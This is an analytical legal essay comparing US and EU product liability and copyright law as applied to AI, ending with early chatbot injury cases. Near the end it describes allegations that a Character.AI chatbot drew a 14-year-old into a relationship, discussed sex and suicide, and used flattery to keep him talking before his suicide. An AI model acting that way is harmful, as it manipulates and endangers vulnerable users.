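The judges in *Winterbottom v. Wright* ruled only on Winterbottom's written claim, much as a judge now does on a motion to dismiss, and that claim relied mainly on a contract he had not signed. Wright was not the coach's manufacturer. American courts nevertheless drew a general rule from the case that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its own buyer. Lawyers call this contractual link "privity of contract". As factories came to sell through shops, the rule left most customers with nobody to sue for carelessness, because they had no contract with the factory and the shopkeeper had usually done nothing wrong.

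### Poison, scaffolds and a coffee urn

New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A wholesaler had put belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled as extract of dandelion. Mary Thomas became gravely ill after taking some that her husband had bought from a druggist, and the court allowed her claim against the wholesaler because the mistake had put human life in "imminent danger". The court kept the general rule, so for the next sixty years lawyers argued about which other goods were dangerous enough to qualify for the exception. The table shows how the same court ruled.

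| Year | Product | Could someone without a contract recover from its maker? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel on a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | Steam boiler that exploded | No |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes |
| 1909 | Coffee urn | Yes |

Danger alone cannot explain this list, since an exploding boiler is at least as dangerous as a coffee urn. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo reviewed the cases and found a principle in them. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and it collapsed under him when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection could have found the bad wood.

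Buick argued that the exception covered only things made to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo replied that nobody thinks of a coffee urn as made for that purpose. He held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, whatever its contracts, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car, yet on Buick's argument he was the only person the company had a duty to protect. Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day".

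Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, said the ruling went further than any earlier decision of the court. The car had been moving at only eight miles an hour, and the wheel company had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels without a known failure. Bartlett was probably right about how far the law had moved, but Cardozo could present the ruling as an application of the poison case because the scaffold and urn cases had already extended the exception well beyond poisons. Cardozo also left open whether component makers could be liable, which he did not have to decide.

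In Callander and Clark's model, exceptions can accumulate but never disappear. But in *MacPherson*, judges simplified the law by replacing a list of dangerous things with a rule based on the reason for the list.

Other courts adopted the new rule at different speeds. A federal appeals court ruled for Cadillac in 1915 in a similar case about a broken wooden wheel, then reversed itself in the same lawsuit in 1919, largely because of Cardozo's opinion. Massachusetts kept the contract requirement until 1946 and Mississippi until 1966. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article, recounts how intermediate appeals courts both helped and hindered the change even within New York. Britain's highest court followed in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. Lord Macmillan, one of the majority, called the New York poison case "a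 sound decision" and cited *MacPherson* as a development of its principle.

### From carelessness to strict liability

MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless, and a customer seldom knows what went wrong in a factory. Some plaintiffs relied instead on an implied warranty, a promise of basic quality that the law reads into a sale. That promise was part of the contract, so again only the buyer could sue. In 1923 New York's highest court, with Cardozo in the majority, rejected the warranty claim of a waitress who bit on a nail in a cake, because her employer had bought the cake.

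Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola in a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the state's highest court upheld her award, reasoning that a jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should openly adopt strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect however careful it was. He reasoned that an injury can ruin one person, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers, and that a manufacturer is best placed to prevent defects.

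Traynor's concurrence was not binding, and it had little effect for sixteen years. Then, in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court stopped requiring a contract between the injured person and the defendant in warranty claims. Claus Henningsen had bought a Plymouth, and ten days after delivery the steering failed while his wife Helen was driving, and the car hit a wall. Fine print on the back of the order form limited the warranty to the replacement of defective parts, and the main American carmakers all used the same terms. The court held unanimously that the implied warranty protected Helen although she had signed nothing, and that the fine print could not remove that protection.

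Warranty law still limited injured consumers in other ways. William Greenman's wife had given him a combined saw, drill and lathe, and a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him on the forehead. He waited more than ten months to complain to the manufacturer, and a California statute required buyers to give prompt notice of a breach of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that the manufacturer was strictly liable in tort, so the notice rule did not bar Greenman's claim. Because judges controlled this part of tort law, Traynor could reach that result without reinterpreting the statute or asking the legislature to amend it.

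Two years later the American Law Institute published section 402A of its second Restatement of torts, drafted under Prosser. The section makes a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" liable for the resulting injuries, even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. Prosser's first draft, in 1961, covered only food. He extended it to products for intimate use on the body, such as cosmetics, and then to all products after *Greenman*.

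A Restatement is supposed to summarise the law, but very few states had strict liability for products when the Institute approved this one. Most adopted it within about a decade. Courts followed one another's non-binding decisions, as they did after *Zeran*, but this time judges could also read two decades of published argument for the change. States probably moved so quickly largely because the Restatement gave them a ready-made text. Courts had taken fifty years to adopt *MacPherson*, which came to them as one state's opinion about a car. A handful of states, including Massachusetts and Virginia, never adopted strict liability for products, although warranty law in some of them leads to similar results.

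### When a design is defective

Section 402A was easy to apply to a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because a court could compare the bottle with others from the same factory. A design defect is present in every unit, so there is no sound one to compare. The test suggested in the Restatement's notes was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many courts later preferred to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. From 1978, California let plaintiffs win under either test.

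The Institute's third Restatement, published in 1998, is narrower. Under its general rule, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 saws without a blade guard. Guards would cost $15 each, or $150,000 in all, and would prevent 20 injuries that cost $50,000 each, or $1 million in all. Under the 1998 test the saw is defective, because the guards would cost much less than the injuries they would prevent. Under a consumer-expectations test it may not be, since anyone can see that the blade is bare. Now suppose a heater very occasionally bursts in a way that no engineer knows how to prevent. It is defective under the consumer-expectations test, because buyers do not expect heaters to burst, but a claim under the 1998 test would normally fail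 because there is no safer design. Anyone injured by an AI system would face the same problem if its developers could not yet prevent the failure through a safer design.

The 1998 test also makes a lawsuit more expensive, because the plaintiff usually needs an expert to describe the better design. It brought design cases most of the way back to asking whether the manufacturer had acted reasonably, which Traynor had wanted to avoid. Connecticut's highest court rejected a draft of the test in 1997, Iowa's adopted the test in 2002, and Pennsylvania's declined to adopt it in 2014. Its reception was more mixed than that of section 402A, perhaps because by 1998 every state had its own precedents to protect.

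Legislatures had intervened by then too. Insurance premiums rose sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the mid-1980s, manufacturers blamed the courts, and many states passed what supporters call tort reform. Some of these statutes cap damages or bar claims over products beyond a certain age. In 1993 Texas required plaintiffs in most design cases to prove that a safer alternative existed. North Carolina went further in 1995 and ruled out strict liability in product cases, so its judges could not adopt Traynor's rule. A Michigan law of the same year shielded drug companies from most claims over federally approved medicines, and the legislature did not repeal it until 2023.

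Judges resisted some of these reforms. In 1997, Illinois's highest court struck down the state's 1995 reform package as unconstitutional. Congress passed a national product liability bill in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it, and the states kept their different rules.

### Mushrooms, charts and software

None of these changes settled whether a product has to be a physical thing. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people gathered and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a defective product because it described deadly species misleadingly.

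The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. It accepted that a book's paper and binding are a product, but the plaintiffs were complaining about the book's ideas. The judges thought strict liability for ideas would make authors and publishers afraid to share them.

To reach that result, the Ninth Circuit had to distinguish several cases in which courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after plane crashes. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that a pilot uses directly, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product, but this was not part of the holding because the lawsuit was not about software.

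The distinction makes sense for a book, whose reader decides what to do with the advice, but less clearly for a program that calculates a dose or steers a machine. Courts had few chances to decide how to treat such programs because most software failures cause financial loss rather than injury. Under the economic loss rule, those disputes usually fall under contract law, where licence terms protect the seller. The 1998 Restatement defined a product as tangible personal property, along with other things sold and used similarly enough, and left later courts to decide whether software qualified.

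In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a program that New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The mother of a man killed by someone the state had released sued over the program's design. The court held that the program was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute, partly because its output was information and guidance. The decision does not bind later courts, and the program did little more than add up a few facts about a defendant. But courts could apply the reasoning about information and guidance to almost any AI system that gives advice, and judges in chatbot cases have begun to decide whether to do so.

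### The directive of 1985

Europe changed its law mainly because of thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957 that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs or other serious injuries before manufacturers withdrew it. In most of Western Europe the families had to prove carelessness, and the normal drug testing of the time may well not have revealed the danger.

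The European Commission proposed a directive on strict liability in 1976, and the member governments adopted it as Directive 85/374 in 1985. An injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but did not have to prove that the producer was careless. A product was defective if it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is close to the American consumer test.

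Every government had a veto, so the directive included a "development risk" defence as a concession. It protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was sold. A company in the position of thalidomide's maker might well have used that defence. Governments could leave it out of their national laws, and Finland is one of the few that did.

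Member states had until 1988 to write the directive into national law, but France finished only in 1998. French courts had meanwhile developed their own protections, some more generous than the directive's. In 2002 the EU Court of Justice ruled that states could not give injured people more rights than the directive did in the areas it covered, so France had to cut back parts of its law.

The directive defined products as movable things and electricity, and did not mention software. In 1988 the Commission said that the definition covered software, but its opinion did not bind courts, and no case on standalone software reached the Court of Justice.

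The closest case was *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its inaccuracy had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. The court in *Winter* had drawn nearly the same line thirty years earlier, under judge-made law rather than a directive.

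### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 text. Legislators chose a new directive over an amendment because so much needed changing, according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union (2024). The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The content of digital files, such as e-books, is still not a product, so the result in *Krone* stands. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice falls somewhere between product and information, because it is software that produces information.

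Other changes deal with problems specific to software. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it still controls the product. Courts may order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a judge may presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. People can also be compensated for the loss of data that they do not use for work.

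The new rules cover products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. A correction to the original text moved the start date one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm's survey found the 27 member states in very different positions in late summer 2026.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
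| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The government described it as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger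 ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

A country's delay in adopting the directive matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out because of the delay may be able to sue the state. Januschewsky, who was preparing to test his first app with outside users, advises anyone releasing software in Austria to act as though the new law already applied there.

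### The proposal the Commission withdrew

The Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, judges would also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive could have helped people the product rules leave out, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by a careless employer's software.

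The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens demanded that the proposal be brought back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act.

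The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them. It does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. The new product directive provides such a claim for many physical injuries and much property damage. Discrimination and purely financial losses remain under the law of each member state, where claimants must usually prove carelessness and may have no way to see how the system worked.

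### Speed, uniformity and legitimacy

Neither route was reliably faster. American judges took 74 years to move from the mail coach case to the Buick case, but only about thirty to move from Traynor's lone opinion to strict liability in most states. European governments took 22 years from the first proposal to the last national law among the early member states. Europe has moved faster on software, with four years between the 2022 proposal for the new directive and its start date, while American courts have left the Ninth Circuit's 1991 remark largely unresolved. But European legislators took 39 years to add software to the original directive's rules.

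The directive made product liability law far more uniform in Europe than the Restatements did in the United States, though not completely uniform. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden proposed an easier test than the directive's for when a judge may presume a defect, and that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. Complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive for American companies, but judges and scholars can see how a rule works in one state before recommending it to others. The 2002 ruling against France prevented much of this experimentation in Europe.

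American judges had a good case that they could legitimately drop the contract requirement, since judges had created it. The legitimacy of strict liability is harder to defend. Traynor's claim that manufacturers can insure cheaply and pass on the cost is the kind of economic judgment that legislatures usually make, and he had little evidence for it. Elected legislators could still reject or limit the rule, and in many states they did. In Europe, elected governments made the choice at the start, but each held a veto, which helps explain why the development risk defence survived.

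European judges will still decide much of what the new directive means, because it keeps the broad standard of the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the first court decisions will have to establish which software errors entitle someone to compensation.

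## Copyright and AI training: fair use in court, a written exception in Europe

American design law and Europe's new product directive both leave judges to apply a broad standard, but the two systems differ much more on copyright in AI training. American judges apply fair use, a standard that earlier judges developed, to decide whether a company may train a model on other people's books and articles. The European Union has a written exception, which it adopted in 2019 with other software in mind.

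### A standard that Congress declined to freeze

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work. Training a model normally involves copying whole works, because developers have to collect and process the text. Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without the owner's consent. American judges trace it to *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), in which Justice Joseph Story ruled against a biographer who had taken 353 pages from an edition of George Washington's papers. Story considered the purpose of the copying, the amount and value of the material taken, and the damage to sales of the original.

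The defence existed only in case law until Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The House committee wrote that the fair use provision restated existing doctrine and that there was "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially while technology was changing quickly. Justice Kagan noted in *Kimble* that the Supreme Court feels freer to revise its readings of the antitrust statute, because Congress meant that statute's terms to change over time. The committee's comment supports a similar argument about fair use, so in principle a mistaken fair use ruling should be easier to correct than the *Brulotte*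 rule on patent royalties.

### Betamax and Google Books

Two film studios sued Sony in 1976 over its Betamax video recorder, which people mostly used to record television programmes and watch them later. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was fair use even though viewers copied entire programmes, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. The Court also held that selling a copying machine with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable for what its customers copy.

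*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is closer to AI training. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without asking their authors. Anyone could search the full text but see only snippets of about an eighth of a page. Judge Pierre Leval of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was fair use because it gave people information about the books without providing a substitute for them. He said the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". He also relied on the fact that even a determined searcher could piece together at most 16% of a book.

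The lawsuit nearly ended without a precedent. Google and the authors agreed to a $125 million settlement in 2008, but the trial judge rejected it in 2011, largely because it would have given Google rights over books whose authors had never consented.

AI companies concluded that they could lawfully copy whole works as input to a machine that produces something else. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the newspaper wants everyone to ignore "a half century of legal history". In one of the briefs OpenAI quoted, a trade association wrote that developers analyse works in training and do not copy them for anyone to read. That describes Google's scans well, but Google's index sent readers to the books, whereas a language model can write text that people read instead of them, which Leval did not have to consider.

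In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court put more weight on whether a commercial copy serves the same purpose as the original. This made it harder to defend copying as fair use just because the result adds something new.

### A search tool for lawyers

Ross Intelligence sold a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are not under copyright. Its established rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

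Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether the copying was fair. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross without a jury. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he relied on *Warhol*, reasoning that Ross had used the headnotes to build a tool that competed with Westlaw. He also counted the harm to Thomson Reuters's potential market for licensing headnotes as training data.

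Judge Bibas noted that "only non-generative AI is before me today." *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) finds the distinction between generative and non-generative AI murky because Bibas never explained why it matters or discussed earlier rulings that had allowed copying for plagiarism detection and library search. His caveat is therefore a weaker safeguard than the warning about sweeping surveillance in *Knotts*, the radio beeper case.

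Bibas let Ross appeal before the case ended, and on September 29, 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed his ruling. It was the first American appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright to protect them, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

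Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, distinguishes Ross from the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's system generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed more directly. On those facts the result seems right. The phrase "ordinary copyright case" could limit the decision to its facts, but a later court could also take it to mean AI training deserves no special allowance. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the reasoning to reach further.

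*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to knowledge, disputes an earlier step in the court's reasoning. Copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, and the group thinks the court misapplied this principle to summaries of the law.

The ruling binds trial judges in only three states, but one of them is Delaware, where many large technology companies are incorporated. Copyright owners can usually sue a company where it is incorporated, although a judge may transfer the case.

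### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two trial judges in San Francisco considered systems that do write text. Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. On June 23, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not.

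The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their text for users, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if they had. They did argue that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by thirteen authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it had a new purpose, so the authors could win only with strong evidence of harm to the market for their books, which they lacked. But he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a pupil cannot help one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He stressed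 that his decision affected only these thirteen authors, who had made the wrong arguments, and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful.

The rulings differ most on which losses count under the fourth factor.

| Ruling | System | Does a lost licence fee for training count? | Does competition from new AI-written works count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* (trial ruling, 2025) | Search tool | Yes | Not at issue |
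| *Bartz* | Chatbot | No | No |
| *Kadrey* | Language model | No | Yes, with evidence |

Suppose a novel earns its author $20,000 a year. A company trains a model on it without buying a licence that might have cost $3,000. The model never reproduces her text, but the next year readers turn to AI-written novels of the same kind, and her income from the book falls to $15,000. Under Bibas's reasoning, the loss that counts is the $3,000 licence fee. Under Chhabria's it is the $5,000 fall in income, and under Alsup's neither counts.

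Bibas's approach is circular, because an owner can claim a lost fee for any use if the law assumes that the user should have paid. Both San Francisco judges rejected it for that reason. The dispute over competing works is harder to settle. Copyright has never protected a novelist from rivals who write a similar book without copying hers, which supports Alsup. But the statute refers to the effect of the use on the market for the original, without limiting it to effects from copies, and the models could not compete this way without the copying. Neither judge had evidence of how many AI-written books were displacing human ones, but Chhabria's view at least allows a court to respond if that evidence appears.

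### What the settlement left undecided

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a December 2025 trial over the pirated books in an authors' class action. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. AP (2026) reports payments of about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work.

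Because the parties settled, the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's ruling on training in that lawsuit. The appeal that followed is about lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that the ruling on training "remains the law today". No court has overturned it, but it is one trial judge's opinion, and another judge on the same court disagreed with part of it within two days. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately, so the fair use question could still reach the Ninth Circuit.

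The amount may influence other companies, much as lawyers study FTC settlements for guidance. But it is a price for piracy, so it gives little indication of what a licence for lawfully acquired books should cost.

Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey* left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated copies while downloading them, so the plaintiffs could not appeal automatically. In June 2026 they asked him for permission to appeal at once, citing the conflicting rulings on a new question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

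### The New York Times case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations have brought similar claims in the same court. Rijo counts 10.8 million works at issue. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, but as of early November 2026 he had not ruled. The US government supports the companies, arguing that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge may find this argument persuasive but does not have to defer to it.

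The evidence will be very different from the thin record in *Kadrey*. The *Times* alleged from the start that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages of its articles nearly word for word, and publishers now sell licences to AI companies, so a market for training data now exists. Several of the briefs that OpenAI quotes attack Chhabria's theory of competing works. The publishers reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

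The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told the judge that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, where *Google Books* is binding, and the judges there would have to decide whether Leval's reasoning about a search index also covers a system that generates text.

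### A European exception from before chatbots

EU copyright law lists specific exceptions rather than providing a general defence like fair use, and copying outside the list needs permission. A 2019 directive on copyright added two exceptions for text and data mining, defined as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions carry out mining for scientific research on works to which they have lawful access. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, for example by machine-readable means if the work is online.

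The Commission's 2016 proposal covered only research. Legislators added the general exception during negotiations, mostly thinking of companies that analyse data. ChatGPT appeared more than three years after they adopted the directive.

The AI Act then built on the exception by requiring companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be part of many systems, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and in particular for respecting reservations under Article 4. Legislators evidently assumed that Article 4 applied to training, since the duty would make little sense otherwise, but they did not amend the exception to say so.

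### Two German cases

In the first major European ruling, a photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled a free dataset of links to nearly 6 billion images with descriptions. LAION had downloaded his picture to check that its description matched. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and a higher court there upheld the result in December 2025, relying on the general exception as well. The agency that sold the photo had banned automated downloading in its website's terms of use. The higher court did not accept this as a machine-readable reservation, given the technology available when LAION copied the photo in 2021. By that reasoning, ordinary written terms may count for copying done today, because current language models can read them. The meaning of "machine-readable" in the directive can change with technology, unlike a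 fixed period such as "one hundred and eighty days".

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT would return the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception covers copying needed for analysis but not storing a whole work in a form the system can reproduce. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. This was a trial-level ruling, open to appeal. Song lyrics are also an extreme example, because they are short and appear on thousands of websites. Most text in a training set appears far less often, and a model is much less likely to be able to repeat it.

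Scholars disagree about whether training an AI model counts as copying in the legal sense at all. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that it does not, because a model encodes statistical patterns, and that Europe's written exception would cover training anyway. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve legally relevant copying.

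### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

A national court can ask the EU Court of Justice to interpret EU law before deciding a case. A court in Budapest made the first such request on generative AI in April 2025. According to REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, a user had asked Google's chatbot to summarise an article about the Hungarian singer Kozsó and his plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton, and the chatbot gave a detailed answer. The article's publisher, Like Company, sued, and also claimed that Google had used its articles for training.

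In November, an advocate general published his opinion, a proposed answer that does not bind the Court's judges. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised them not to answer the questions on training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on these articles. He still discussed training at length, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He argued that training involves copying but that the text and data mining exception covers it.

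He took a stricter view of chatbots that look up articles while answering. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a provider can breach publishers' rights if its answers let people skip the article or if it scrapes past a paywall, though anyone may still repeat the facts. This is close to Wikimedia's position in New York. Both would allow most training but restrict what a chatbot does with a particular article.

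The Court has not yet ruled. If it follows Szpunar's advice and does not decide the training question, a later case with better facts can settle it. If it adopts his views on training, a dispute over one summary will settle the question for the whole EU, even though the publisher could not show that its work was in the training data. American courts would normally refuse to decide the question on those facts, but an American judge can also write broadly about questions a case does not raise, as Wilkinson did in *Zeran*.

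### Whose facts

Europe has settled more of its law on this than the United States so far. By default, a company may mine any work it can lawfully access until the owner objects. The AI Act's copyright duty now depends on that rule, and changing the rule would take new legislation. The directive requires the Commission to review it, but no earlier than June 2026. Legislators chose the rule with search tools and data analysis in mind, and it leaves each author to object, often before she knows who is copying her work.

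*America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) credits the common law with avoiding premature assumptions about AI and warns that European-style legislation can quickly become outdated. The definition of text and data mining has lasted better than that warning suggests, since courts have found it broad enough to cover a technology its drafters had not seen. The default seems more likely to cause trouble than the definition.

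American courts have settled little by comparison. The only appellate ruling concerns a search tool from a company that no longer exists, and the rulings on chatbots and language models bind only the parties to those lawsuits. The law could still shift without a new ruling, because each licence a cautious AI company buys to avoid a lawsuit adds to the evidence of a market for training data. A judge who reasons as Bibas did would count that evidence against the next company that copies without paying.

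Solow-Niederman (2024) notes in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that many of the early lawsuits over generative AI rest on copyright, partly because courts tend to dismiss privacy claims, but that much of the worry among artists and writers is about losing work to machines, which copyright law was not designed to deal with. Szpunar likewise cautions that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has no copyright claim in either the American or the European system if the developer never copied her pictures.

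## Chatbots: the first rulings on injury and false statements

Copyright law doesn't protect people whom a chatbot misleads, defames or encourages to harm themselves. Some have sued for negligence, defamation and defective design, under rules that judges developed for newspapers and machines. Four decisions on such claims have received most of the attention so far. None came from an appeals court, and the lawsuit with the longest opinion was settled.

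### A teenager and a fictional queen

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, he fell in love with one of them, withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character.

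His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before and after they built the app. The defendants moved to dismiss. In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true and let every claim proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed partly because Garcia had not been present during the conversations.

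The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product, so strict liability could not apply. Courts had long refused to treat ideas and words as products, as the Ninth Circuit did with the mushroom encyclopedia. Conway separated Garcia's allegations about what the characters had said about sex and suicide from her allegations about the app's design. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

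The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. The mannerisms in the complaint include typing "Uhm" and stuttering to convey nervousness, and both reach the user as words, as do flattery and urging someone to keep talking. A plaintiff can describe nearly any trait of a language model as a design choice, and the developer can describe the same trait as expression. Missing age checks are a much easier case because a company could add them without changing what the characters say.

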